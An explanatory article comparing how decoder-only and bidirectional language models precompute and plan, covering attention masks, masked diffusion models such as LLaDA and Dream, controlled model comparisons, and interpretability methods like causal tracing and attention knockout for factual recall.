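# Precomputation and planning in autoregressive and bidirectional language models

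## What the attention mask lets each kind of model prepare

A language model is a neural network that takes part of a passage and outputs a probability for every word or word fragment that might continue the passage or fill a gap in it. Nearly all large language models are transformers, arranged in one of two ways. In a decoder-only model, such as Meta's Llama 3, each position in the text can draw only on itself and earlier positions. In a bidirectional model, such as the text encoder BERT, each position can also draw on later ones.

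The attention mask affects how a model handles facts. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" has a subject (Marie Curie), a relation (was born in) and an object (Warsaw). A decoder-only model processes the name without access to the relation that follows, so it cannot limit its work at the name to her birthplace. A bidirectional model can, because it has access to the relation when it processes the name. It is easy to infer too much from this difference.

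### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector that also encodes its position. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, typically 12 to 96 (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025). A hidden state is the vector at one token position after a given layer. Each layer has two sublayers, attention and a small feedforward network (the MLP), and each sublayer adds its output to the vector at each position.

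Attention moves information between positions. The model computes a query vector for position i, and a key vector and a value vector for every position j that i may attend to. The dot product of the query and a key, divided by the square root of their dimension, gives a score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the output is the weighted sum of the values. A layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel.

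Unlike attention, the MLP processes each position independently, as *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) notes. Information can therefore move between positions only through attention, so the attention mask determines which positions a hidden state can contain information from.

In a decoder-only model that rule is the causal mask. Before the softmax, the model sets the score for every later position to minus infinity, which gives that position a weight of zero:

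output at i = sum of weight(i, j) × value(j), over all j ≤ i

Bidirectional attention uses the same formula as causal attention without the masking step, and the rest of the layer is unchanged (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026 draft of *Speech and Language Processing*). Their 2025 draft includes the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired" and a version ending in "wide". Under a causal mask, the state at "it" is computed without access to the last word, so that state may carry traces of both the chicken and the road. A bidirectional model can use the last word to resolve the reference in the state at "it".

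The mask has no effect on next-token output in a one-layer model, and Ewer, Chae and colleagues (2024) prove in *ENTP* that one-layer decoders and one-layer bidirectional models are equivalent for this purpose. In both, the final position can attend to the whole text, and with one layer it attends only to the initial vectors, which the mask does not change. With two or more layers, it also attends to states computed at earlier positions, which do depend on the mask. At that depth, each architecture can express some functions that the other cannot, although the proofs concern exact equality over unbounded inputs and provide little evidence about practical differences.

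### How the models learn and generate

Decoder-only models normally learn by next-token prediction. At every position, the model outputs a distribution over the next token, and the loss is the sum of the negative log probabilities of the actual next tokens. Without the attention mask, the task would be trivial, because each position could attend to the token it has to predict.

Bidirectional models usually learn by masked-token prediction instead. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) gives the example of masking "early" and "worm" in "The early bird catches the worm" and training the model to recover both from the remaining words. BERT's training procedure samples 15% of tokens, then replaces 80% of the sample with the mask symbol and 10% with random tokens, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. Only sampled tokens contribute to the loss.

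In next-token training, the model uses the state at "Curie" to predict the word after the name. In masked training, if the name isn't sampled for prediction, its state receives a training signal only through its effect on predictions at other positions. A difference between the subject states of two off-the-shelf models may therefore come entirely from the loss rather than the attention mask.

Masked diffusion models generate text by filling in masked positions over several steps, so Jurafsky and Martin's statement that masked language models are not used for generation holds for BERT and its relatives but not for these models. In *Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained LLaDA, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, on 2.3 trillion tokens. For each training passage, they drew a masking ratio t at random between 0 and 1, masked each token with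 probability t, and computed the loss on the masked tokens with a weight of 1/t. Varying the ratio trains the model on text ranging from nearly complete to nearly empty. It also makes the loss an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of the text, which BERT's fixed ratio does not.

LLaDA begins generation with the prompt followed by a fully masked response, whose length the user sets. At each step, it predicts all masked tokens at once, keeps some of the predictions and re-masks the rest. When a step lowers the masked fraction of the response from t to s, the model re-masks, on average, a fraction s/t of its predictions. With eight tokens and four equal steps, it keeps two predictions and re-masks six, then re-masks four, then two, then none. It can choose which predictions to re-mask at random or by lowest confidence. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) introduced iLLaDA,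 another fully bidirectional 8-billion-parameter model trained from scratch.

He, Welleck and Fried (2026), in *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models*, describe a simpler variant that fills in one token per step in a scheduled order. They point out that the positions still masked also contribute to the computation. At every step, the model predicts a token for each of them and discards the prediction, but the position being filled can attend to their hidden states.

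### "Autoregressive" is not the opposite of "bidirectional"

An autoregressive model generates text one token at a time, conditioning each token on the ones before it. A model can be both autoregressive and bidirectional, because "bidirectional" describes its attention rather than how it generates text.

Ewer and colleagues built such a model, ENTP, which runs full bidirectional attention over the text so far, predicts the next token from the final position, appends it, and repeats the whole computation for the next token. It generates text strictly left to right without a causal mask. A decoder can store the keys and values of earlier tokens, so each new token takes time proportional to the length n of the text, while ENTP needs time proportional to n². *Autoregressive Image Generation without Vector Quantization* (2024) argues that image models can also perform autoregression with either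 causal or bidirectional attention.

Bidirectional models can also generate text from left to right. He and colleagues treat left-to-right generation as a special case of their schedule, and LLaDA has a mode that fills blocks of text from left to right. Prefix decoders combine the two kinds of attention, attending in both directions within the input and causally after it.

| Model | Attention | Generation | Can the subject's state depend on a relation that follows it? |
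|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder-only | Causal | Left to right | No |
| Prefix decoder | Bidirectional in the input, causal after it | Left to right | Yes, if the relation is in the input |
| ENTP | Bidirectional over the text so far | Left to right | Yes |
| BERT | Bidirectional | Generally none | Yes |
| LLaDA | Bidirectional | Masks filled over several steps | Yes |

### Identical states, and a count of bits

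The "No" in the table holds exactly. Consider two prompts that differ only after the subject, such as "Marie Curie was born in" and "Marie Curie was married to". In a decoder-only model, the hidden state at "Curie" is the same in both prompts at every layer. Each position's initial vector depends only on its token, and each layer computes a position's new state from the previous layer's states at that position and earlier ones. Up to "Curie", all of these are identical in the two prompts. This is true for any weights and any training data, so a difference larger than rounding error indicates a bug in the experiment.

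In a bidirectional model, the state at "Curie" can differ between the two prompts from the first layer onward, but it doesn't have to. The attention weights from the name to the relation could be close to zero, or the model could simply not use the information they bring in.

The same fact lets a decoder store its keys and values, since later tokens can never change them. Ewer and colleagues call this store "precomputed" memory, but the term means only that the stored states are reused. They may contain nothing the model computed to help answer a later question.

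A simple calculation shows how much information the identical state might have to hold. Suppose each subject has 20 attributes, such as birthplace, employer and spouse, and each independently takes one of 1,000 equally likely values. Specifying one value takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. If the subject's state has to supply the answer to whichever question comes next, it must specify all 20 values, which takes about 200 bits, compared with about 10 if the question is already available. Realistic figures would be lower, because real attributes overlap (a birthplace of Warsaw almost determines the country) and some values are far more common than others.

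Looking up 20 values and writing them in a form that later attention heads can read separately would plausibly be harder than storing them. Storage alone would probably not be a problem, because BERT's hidden states have 768 dimensions, which at 16 bits per number is room for about 12,000 bits.

### Why a decoder need not look anything up early

Decoder-only models don't have to precompute a subject's attributes. The 200-bit figure assumes that whatever reads the subject's state stores no facts itself, which is false in a transformer because the same weights operate at every position.

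Alternatively, the model can defer the lookup and pass on only the subject's identity from the subject position. At the last token of the relation, where the model must produce the answer, attention fetches that identity, and the later layers look up the single value that belongs to the pair (Marie Curie, was born in). For a model that holds facts about a million subjects, the identity takes log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits. This is enough to determine all 20 values for a reader with access to the weights, because a million subjects can have at most a million different sets of attributes.

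Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, describe the same choice in an artificial task that uses numbers instead of names. At some positions, a two-layer model has to output the sum of sin(10x) over the ten preceding inputs x. One algorithm computes each sine in layer 1, at the position of its input, and the later position only fetches the results and adds them. The other does nothing in layer 1, then fetches the ten raw inputs and computes all ten sines in layer 2, at the position that outputs the sum. Both obey the causal mask. Wu and colleagues expected the second algorithm to do much worse at equal model size, because it has to compute a ten-dimensional nonlinear function in a single layer. That penalty does not carry over directly to facts, since a model that delays looking up a fact has to retrieve only one value.

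The limited number of layers may still favour early lookups. A deferred lookup has to fit into the layers that remain once the answer position has both the relation and the identity, whereas lookups at the subject position can happen before that point. The effect of this trade-off on a trained model is hard to predict from the architecture. Only measurement can show whether decoder-only models build up many attributes at the subject's last token, a pattern known as subject enrichment, and whether bidirectional models look up every attribute at the name, which they could do but do not need to.

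On some tasks, a decoder may be unable to do useful work at early positions. Ewer and colleagues devised one such task, Count3, in which the model receives n numbers and must count the pairs whose sum plus the last number is divisible by n. A decoder processes the earlier positions before n or the last number is available. If a conjecture about the best possible algorithm is correct, a decoder of fixed width needs more layers as n grows. That argument does not apply to a bidirectional model, because it recomputes every earlier state once the last number is present.

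### Precomputation without planning

Precomputation here means that a model computes information at one position and uses it only at another position or a later step. The definition applies regardless of why the computation happens. Training may reward the computation for its later use (pre-caching), or features that serve the current prediction may happen to help later ones (breadcrumbs).

Planning is a narrower idea. A model plans when it represents a specific later output in advance and that representation also shapes the text leading up to it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give two conditions. The representation must cause the model to produce a particular token or concept at least two tokens ahead, and to write a context that fits it.

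Their example of the first condition without the second is "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already have a representation of Austin at the word "Texas", and removing it may stop the model from writing "Austin" later. That would be precomputation, but it would be planning only if the representation also caused the model to write "is", which is unlikely because "is" is easy to predict without knowing the capital.

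The natural continuation of "Someone who handles financial records is" is "an accountant", so the model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun. In the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3, a family of open models, Hanna and Ameisen found internal features for "accountant" that were active at "is" and raised the probability of "an". When they set such planning features to zero, the model did worse on the cases that called for "an". This is planning over a very short distance, since the model's choice of article depended on the noun that would follow it.

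Both conditions are causal, so a probe (a small trained classifier) that predicts a future word from a hidden state does not show that either is met. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many tokens ahead, though the task requires no planning. *Before the Choice* (2026) adds that a state may reveal possible continuations because it encodes general relations in the environment, or because the decoder applied to it learned to reconstruct them. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that most models encoded information at a line break that could be used for planning, but their output still depended on the last word before the break.

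Tests of factual recall can detect precomputation but not planning when the experimenter supplies the words before the answer. Given "Marie Curie was born in", the model writes only the object, so it writes no earlier words that a plan could shape. If the model writes the rest of the sentence after the name, planning becomes possible even under a causal mask, because a representation of Warsaw at "Curie" could make the model more likely to write "was born in".

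## Choosing models that differ in only one respect

Suppose an experimenter finds that the state at "Curie" encodes ten attributes in Llama 3 and only three in LLaDA. The two models have different attention masks, but they were also trained with different losses and on different amounts of text. Only LLaDA recomputes earlier states as it generates, and the two may generate words in different orders. Any of these differences could contribute to the gap, and each would lead us to expect different results in other models.

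### Five explanations

If the attention mask is responsible, the gap should appear between a causal and a bidirectional model trained on the same text with the same loss. The causal model's state at the name should hold many attributes regardless of what the prompt asks next, and the bidirectional model's state should hold mainly those relevant to the question. The mask's effect on planning is less clear, because a causal mask does not prevent a model from representing a later word early, though it may affect where the model holds that representation. A causal model can hold it only at positions it has already reached, while a masked diffusion model can also hold it at the masked position where the word will go.

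The training loss alone could produce the same pattern. Facts about Curie affect which word is likely to follow her name, so next-token training rewards looking up some of her attributes there. Masked training provides no such incentive at a visible name. If the loss is responsible, changing only the mask should have little effect on the subject state. In the case of planning, masked training directly rewards predicting words several positions ahead while the words in between are still missing. Next-token training rewards representing a later word early only if this helps predict the words in between or, eventually, the later word itself.

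A decoder's states are the same whether it stores them or recomputes them. Its state at the subject's name is therefore final, and the model has to use it for every later word, including words on matters that the prompt has not raised. If this is why that state holds so many attributes, a bidirectional model that processes its prompt once and keeps the result should also hold more attributes than the next word requires. A bidirectional model that recomputes its states at each step could hold only what the next word requires. It could also work out its plan again at each step, so the representation of the plan might move or change as the text grows.

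Generation order cannot directly explain a difference in the subject state when the prompt is fixed and the answer is a single token, because the model generates only one token. But order matters a great deal for planning. LLaDA might fill in "accountant" first and then choose "an" to agree with it. Someone who saw only the finished sentence could mistake this for planning. Running one model in both orders would show whether the order was responsible.

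Finally, a larger model, or one trained on more text, probably has more facts to retrieve. Hanna and Ameisen also found that latent planning emerges with scale. If scale or data explains the gap between Llama 3 and LLaDA, there should be a similar gap between two decoders that differ as much in size or training text.

### Ettin

Ettin, a suite built for comparing the two architectures, is the closest match among published language models. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained a decoder and a bidirectional encoder at each of six sizes, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters, on the same 2 trillion tokens. Each pair has the same number of layers, widths and learning rate, but the two models differ in their attention mask and loss. The decoder learns to predict the next token, and the encoder learns to recover masked tokens, which make up 30% of the text for most of training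 and 15% in the final phase.

Ettin therefore rules out scale and data as explanations, but the attention mask and the loss still change together, so their effects can't be separated. The two losses also provide different amounts of training signal from the same text. Over 2 trillion tokens, the decoder makes about 2 trillion scored predictions and the encoder makes about 0.6 trillion.

The suite is useful for this kind of work because Weller and colleagues released more than 200 checkpoints along with the order of the training data, so an experimenter could see when in training a difference between subject states appears. Its main drawback is that the models are small. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that the models answered without access to documents, the 150-million-parameter decoder scored 11.2% and the largest decoder 29.3%. The encoders did much worse on these questions when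 made to generate answers. An experiment on factual recall would have to use only facts that both members of a pair can produce, and there may be few of these at the smaller sizes.

Weller and colleagues also trained finished models for another 50 billion tokens on the opposite objective. Turning a decoder into an encoder, or the reverse, changes mask and loss together, so this cross-training does not separate their effects either. It does indicate roughly how long the effects of a model's first training last. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, decoders retrained as encoders stayed close to their original scores. An ordinary encoder with 150 million parameters scored 89.2, against 88.2 for a decoder with 400 million. On the search benchmark MS MARCO, retraining helped decoders of every size, but at 400 million parameters the retrained decoder still scored 41.4,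 against 42.2 for the encoder.

On generative tasks, encoders retrained as decoders roughly matched the original decoders at 68 million parameters but were more than 6 points behind at 1 billion. The largest retrained encoder scored 18.9 on the mathematics problems in GSM8K, compared with 32.0 for the original decoder, though it did better on the multiple-choice questions in MMLU (37.0 compared with 27.0).

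Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), however, found that next-token training followed by masked training was the better recipe for encoders in nearly all cases. Weller and colleagues attribute that result to training on only 100 billion tokens, a scale at which next-token training benefits from having a loss on every token. Benchmark scores are also only indirect evidence of what hidden states contain. Still, the cross-training results are a reason for caution about any pair in which one model was made by further training the other.

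### Dream and DiffuGPT

Dream is such a model. To make it, Ye, Xie and colleagues (*Dream 7B*, 2025) started from the weights of the decoder Qwen2.5-7B, kept its configuration, and trained it as a masked diffusion model on another 580 billion tokens of openly available text, code and mathematics. Qwen2.5 had already been trained on 18 trillion tokens, so the conversion added about 3%. Ettin's cross-training added 2.5%.

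Dream also keeps its parent's practice of predicting each token from the state at the previous position. Most masked diffusion models instead predict a masked token from the state at its own position. When the word after "Curie" is masked, Dream predicts it from the state at "Curie", so its loss can reward looking up attributes at the name, much as next-token training does. If Dream and Qwen2.5 have similar subject states, the similarity could come from the inherited weights or from predicting from the previous position, and it would be weak evidence about bidirectional models in general.

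Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, looked directly for inherited computation. They scored the connections between attention heads and MLPs by their estimated contribution to the answer, then compared the top 1,000 in Qwen2.5 with the top 1,000 in Dream. Based on the overlap they report, the models shared about 320 of these connections on a task that involves identifying which person in a short story received something. Removing the shared connections cut accuracy to 28.1%, whereas removing as many unshared ones left it at 92.4%. On Countdown, where the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, only about 16 connections were shared, and the average depth of the important components moved from layer 16.5 to 4.8.

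Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion tends to preserve inherited pathways when the preceding text determines the answer, and to reorganise them when the answer depends on the whole sequence. The depth figures support this better than the overlap does, because filling in a missing phrase from the text on both sides is a whole-sequence task, yet its overlap was slightly higher than that of the story task. If the conclusion is even roughly right, it counts against using Dream to study factual recall. The preceding text determines how to complete "Marie Curie was born in", so Dream would be expected to keep working like Qwen2.5 on such a task. Kong and colleagues attribute the changes they found to the conversion as a whole, because the loss, generation method, data and course of optimisation all changed at once.

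The same caution applies to benchmark results. Ye and colleagues report Sudoku scores of 81.0 for Dream and 21.0 for Qwen2.5, and treat such gaps as evidence that diffusion models are better at planning. LLaDA, which is bidirectional like Dream, scored 46.0. The 35-point gap between the two bidirectional models is larger than the 25-point gap between LLaDA and Qwen2.5, so something other than the mask has a large effect on this score.

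Gong and colleagues (2025) converted GPT-2 and Llama models with between 127 million and 7 billion parameters into masked diffusion models called DiffuGPT and DiffuLLaMA. DiffuGPT is related to GPT-2 roughly as Dream is to Qwen2.5, and Dream's offset comes from this work. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) pairs GPT-2-medium with a DiffuGPT of 355 million parameters. Experiments on a pair this small take little compute, but the pair has the same basic problem as Dream and Qwen2.5, because the diffusion model inherits its weights but has both a new mask and a new loss.

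### LLaDA and Llama 3

Nie and colleagues trained LLaDA from scratch, so it cannot have inherited anything from a decoder. Park and Jo compare it with Llama 3 8B because the two match in parameter count and depth. Both have 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 dimensions, but they match in few other respects.

| | Llama 3 8B | LLaDA 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 15 trillion | 2.3 trillion |
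| Width inside each MLP | 14,336 | 12,288 |
| Key and value heads | 8 | 32 |
| Vocabulary | 128,000 | 126,464 |

The two middle rows follow from the difference in storage. In Llama 3, groups of attention heads share their keys and values, which makes the store smaller. LLaDA has no such store, so Nie and colleagues gave each head its own keys and values for simplicity, then made the MLPs about 14% narrower than Llama 3's to keep the total size comparable. This complicates research on facts, because Park and Jo's tracing points to the MLPs at the last subject token in both kinds of model. The vocabularies also differ, so the last token of a name may not cover the same letters in both models.

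The models also differ in their instruction tuning. Park and Jo used the instruction-tuned versions of both models, and Nie and colleagues attribute the tuned LLaDA's slightly lower scores than the tuned Llama 3's to the lack of reinforcement learning in LLaDA's tuning.

The models in this pair differ in so many ways that a gap between them could have almost any cause. The pair is more informative when the models agree, because the shared property has appeared despite those differences and without common weights. Agreement between LLaDA and Dream is useful for a similar reason, and *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that its account of factual lookup in LLaDA also holds in Dream.

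Nie and colleagues also trained a smaller, much better controlled pair. The decoder and the masked diffusion model each have 1.5 billion parameters, with the same architecture, data and other settings. They used the pair to compare how benchmark scores rise with computation. For our purposes, it has the same strengths and weaknesses as Ettin, though the diffusion model's masking ratio varies from passage to passage.

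### Gemma with the mask switched at fine-tuning

Suganthan, Moiseev and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks*, come closer to changing only the mask. They fine-tuned Gemma 2, a decoder from Google, on classification and similarity tasks, once with its causal mask and once with a bidirectional one. Both versions had the same starting weights, fine-tuning data and task loss.

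The size of the effect depended on which states the classifier used. When it used the average over all positions, the 2-billion-parameter model scored 84.5 with the causal mask and 89.4 with the bidirectional one. When it used only the last token, which can attend to the whole input under either mask, the scores were 88.6 and 89.1. The last-token gap was also half a point in the 9-billion-parameter model. Most of the benefit of bidirectional attention in the smaller model therefore disappears when the classifier doesn't directly use the causal model's early positions, although Suganthan and colleagues call the benefit dramatic.

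This is good evidence that the mask affects how useful early states are for classification, but much weaker evidence about subject enrichment. Gemma learned its facts under a causal mask, and fine-tuning on between 2,490 and 392,702 labelled examples per task may leave the way it retrieves them largely unchanged. The fine-tuned models also don't generate text, so they can't be used to study planning.

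### Prefix language models

In a prefix language model, or prefix decoder, the state at "Curie" can depend on a relation anywhere in the input. Once the model starts to generate, that state is fixed, and the model can store it as a decoder does. A prefix model therefore differs from a decoder in its mask over the input, but not in how it stores states or the order in which it generates tokens.

An ordinary decoder learns to predict the tokens of its input as well as those of its output. A prefix model cannot usefully do this, because each input token can attend to the one that follows it. *Decoder-Only or Encoder-Decoder?* (Fu, Lam and colleagues, 2023) treats the loss on the input as a separate component and argues that it reduces overfitting. This loss also trains a decoder to use the state at "Curie" to predict the next word, so a fair comparison would have to remove it from the decoder's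 training too.

Encoder-decoder models are a poor substitute for prefix models because they differ from decoder-only models in several further ways. Fu and colleagues note, among other differences, that encoder-decoder models process the input and the output with separate networks that don't share parameters, and that the decoder attends only to the encoder's final layer.

### Encoder-only next-token prediction

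Encoder-only next-token prediction (ENTP) keeps the next-token loss and left-to-right generation but drops the causal mask and recomputes every state for each new token. If E is the bidirectional network, the prediction after n tokens is

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = E(x₁, …, xₙ)ₙ

where the final subscript picks out the last position. During training, every prediction needs its own pass. The state at "Curie" takes one value when the model is predicting "was", another when it is predicting "born", and so on. A decoder uses a single value throughout.

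ENTP therefore does not need to prepare anything at the name before the question appears. It can still precompute in the sense used here, because within a single pass it may look up a birthplace at "Curie" in an early layer and use it at "in" in a later one. Unlike in a causal decoder, this lookup can depend on the relation.

Ewer and colleagues show that a bidirectional model can also imitate a decoder. Adding extra dimensions to the queries and keys can push the attention scores for later positions far below zero, which has the effect of a causal mask. The number of extra dimensions needs to grow only with the logarithm of the text's length. So the architecture allows ENTP to store every attribute in the subject state, as a decoder might.

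The reverse does not hold if their conjecture about Count3, the pair-counting task with divisor n, is correct. One method checks every pair after the last number arrives, which takes about n² steps, and another builds a table of remainders after division by n, which takes about n units of memory. The conjecture is that every algorithm needs at least about that many steps or that much memory. A decoder with L layers and width D takes about nLD steps on each token, so L must grow with n for it to check every pair. L must also grow with n if the decoder uses tables. The remainders change with n, so a decoder that gives the answer at every length needs a new table each time. Those tables take about n² units of storage in all, and the decoder has room for only about nLD.

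To test this, Ewer and colleagues generated sequences that began with 16 random integers and extended them to 64 by the Count3 rule. A small ENTP model learned the task almost perfectly, while a small decoder failed. A version of BERT fine-tuned as an ENTP model also succeeded, but Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o did poorly after fine-tuning, even with code for the task in the prompt. A prefix model with bidirectional attention over the first 16 numbers did slightly better than the decoder but also failed. This suggests that recomputation matters and that bidirectional attention over the input is not enough, but it isn't conclusive because the prefix model also had a causal mask over the other 48 numbers.

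Count3 is designed so that stored work goes out of date. When Ewer and colleagues used a related task with a fixed divisor, a fixed reference number and no counting, both architectures got more than 99% of sequences entirely right. Recalling facts about Marie Curie is more like this second task than like Count3, since her birthplace does not change as the prompt gets longer. The Count3 results therefore give little reason to expect decoders to be bad at recalling facts.

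On more ordinary tasks, the differences were smaller. ENTP needed fewer examples to learn addition and generalized better to numbers longer than those in training. On web text, averaged over two training runs, it reached a validation perplexity of 103.8, against 110.0 for the decoder (perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and lower is better). Its error rate on a small pronoun-resolution test was 38.0%, against 43.5% for the decoder. The models were the same size, but ENTP used far more computation per token, which may explain part of its advantage. Ewer and colleagues did not test factual recall, and models this weak would probably recall few facts.

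ENTP is the most useful existing design for ruling out the loss and the generation order as explanations, but it changes the mask and recomputation together. It also differs from a decoder more subtly in training. A decoder uses the same state at "Curie" to predict the next word and to inform all later positions, whereas ENTP has discarded the state that predicts the next word by the time it answers the question. If a decoder held more attributes at the name, using one state for both purposes might be the reason. A prefix model would help because its subject state, like ENTP's, can depend on the relation, but stays fixed during generation. For a one-token answer, a prefix model and an ENTP model run the same computation on the prompt, so any difference between them would have to come from training.

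In the table below, "differs" means that the explanation remains open for that comparison.

| Comparison | Attention mask | Training loss | Stored or recomputed states | Generation order | Scale and data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ettin decoder and encoder | Differs | Differs | Differs | Can be matched | Same |
| Qwen2.5 and Dream | Differs | Differs | Differs | Can be matched | Same size and starting weights; Dream has extra data |
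| GPT-2 and DiffuGPT | Differs | Differs | Differs | Can be matched | Similar size, shared starting weights; DiffuGPT has extra training |
| Llama 3 8B and LLaDA 8B | Differs | Differs | Differs | Can be matched | Similar size; data differ |
| 1.5-billion-parameter decoder and LLaDA | Differs | Differs | Differs | Can be matched | Same |
| Gemma 2 fine-tuned with each mask | Differs in fine-tuning only | Same | No generation | No generation | Same |
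| Decoder and prefix model | Differs over the input | Differs, unless the decoder's loss skips the input | Same | Same | Same if trained as a pair |
| Decoder and ENTP | Differs | Same, but falls on different states | Differs | Same | Same; ENTP uses more computation |

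## Measuring what a decoder-only model holds about a subject

All of these comparisons require measuring what a hidden state contains, and published studies of decoder-only models do this in roughly the same way. The experimenter chooses facts that the model knows, reads the hidden state at the last token of the subject after each layer, and scores how many true attributes can be recovered from it. The experimenter then intervenes to test whether the model's answer depends on that state.

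The last token of a subject's name is the natural place to measure what a decoder holds about the subject, because only that token can attend to the whole name. At "Marie", the decoder can't yet distinguish Marie Curie from Marie Antoinette.

### Choosing facts and reading the state

An attribute may be missing from the hidden state because the model has not learned it, so the experimenter has to check that the model can produce the attribute when prompted. Many studies use CounterFact, a set of prompts about simple facts that Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). Meng and colleagues let the model continue each prompt, kept the cases in which it named the correct object before any other capitalised word, and sampled 1,000 of them. This standard is fairly loose, since the correct object had an average probability of only 27.0%.

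In a study of 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind kept only athletes for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. Without a threshold like this, the sample would include athletes whose sport the model had guessed by luck. A model that guessed at random among the three sports would be right for about 333 of 1,000 athletes it did not know.

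To count the attributes a state holds, the experimenter should use a separate prompt for each one, such as Curie's birthplace, employer and spouse. The subject should come before the relation in each prompt, because even a decoder's subject state can depend on a question that precedes it.

One way to read a state is to project it onto the vocabulary. The model's output step normally turns the final layer's state into next-token probabilities. The experimenter applies that step to a state from an earlier layer and looks at the highest-ranked tokens. This requires no training, but the result is only approximate, especially in the early layers.

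The alternative is to train a probe for each attribute on some subjects and test it on others. Good accuracy on new subjects rules out simple memorisation by the probe, but it doesn't prove that the model retrieved the attribute. A probe for nationality might do well on "Kowalski" because the spelling suggests a Polish name. Running the same kind of probe on the initial token vectors gives a baseline for such clues. Even if the model did retrieve the attribute, it may never use it, so an intervention is needed to test whether it does.

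### Causal tracing

Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced, compares three runs of the same prompt:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally. The experimenter records every hidden state and the probability of the correct object.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the initial vectors of all the subject's tokens, which usually makes the correct object much less likely.
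3. In the restored run, the noise is the same, but the experimenter overwrites one hidden state with its value from the clean run. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

The indirect effect of the restored state is the share of the lost probability that it recovers:

indirect effect = (p_restored − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted)

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reports probabilities for "Seattle" when the prompt asks which city the Space Needle is in: 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run. If restoring one state raised the corrupted run's probability to 0.600, the indirect effect would be 0.599 / 0.922, or about 0.65. Repeating this restoration for every position and layer produces a map of where the information is. The values do not have to add up to one, because restoring an early state also repairs later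 states that depend on it.

Meng and colleagues call the numerator alone the "indirect effect", measured in percentage points, and the denominator the "total effect". In GPT-2 XL, a decoder with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, the noise reduced the average probability of the correct object from 27.0% to 8.5%, a total effect of 18.6 points. The noise had a standard deviation three times that of the token vectors. With noise a third as large, the total effect was too small for the method to work well.

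Restoring states at the last position of the prompt recovered much of the probability, which is unsurprising because the model reads its answer from there. The new finding was a second site at the last subject token. Restoring the single state after layer 15 at this position recovered 8.7 points on average, or about 47% of the total effect. (The paper's appendix gives a restored probability of 15.0% for what appears to be the same state, which would be only about 35%.)

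Meng and colleagues then restored either the MLP outputs or the attention outputs alone, ten layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring the attention outputs recovered 1.6. The pattern was similar in two larger decoders, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion).

Restoring the state at the end of "Space Needle" also restores the information that the subject is the Space Needle. A model that deferred the lookup would need that information, so a large indirect effect does not show that the state contains Seattle. In another, more relevant experiment, Meng and colleagues restored a state at the last subject token but held the later MLP outputs at that token to their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers mostly kept theirs. Holding the attention outputs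 to their corrupted values instead did not produce this pattern.

Later positions therefore rely on computation by the middle MLPs at the subject token. This is evidence against the hypothesis that the model passes on the raw name and leaves all the work to later positions. However, these MLPs might only combine the pieces of the name into a single code for the subject, without adding any attributes.

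Meng and colleagues took their results as evidence that middle-layer MLPs store facts. To test this, they built ROME, a method that changes one fact by editing one MLP weight matrix, and it worked well. But Hase and colleagues found that tracing does not predict where an edit will succeed. They edited 652 facts in GPT-J at different layers and compared each edit's success with the tracing effect at the same layer. Layer choice explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. ROME's average success score was above 96% at every layer they tested except the last, even though tracing located many facts outside the layers that ROME normally edits.

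A successful edit therefore doesn't confirm that the edited layer stored the fact. Hase and colleagues still think that tracing shows which states carry the information as the model runs, and those states are what matter for precomputation. But tracing shouldn't be used to decide which weights store a fact.

### Attention knockout

Tracing shows which states can bring the answer back, but not how their information reaches the position where the model answers. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied this with attention knockout, which leaves the input intact and blocks connections between positions. To stop position r from attending to position c, the experimenter changes the attention scores before the softmax, just as the causal mask does for later positions:

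score(r, c) = −∞, for every head in the chosen layers

Suppose that in "Marie Curie was born in", an attention head at "in" gives a weight of 0.6 to "Curie", 0.3 to "born" and 0.1 to "in" itself. Blocking "Curie" changes the weights to 0, 0.75 and 0.25, because they must still sum to one. If this lowers the probability of "Warsaw" from 0.50 to 0.20, the relative change is −60%.

Geva and colleagues applied knockout to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using about 1,200 CounterFact prompts for each model. They blocked several adjacent layers at once (nine in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J) so that the information could not pass through a neighbouring layer. When they stopped the last position from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt reduced it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers.

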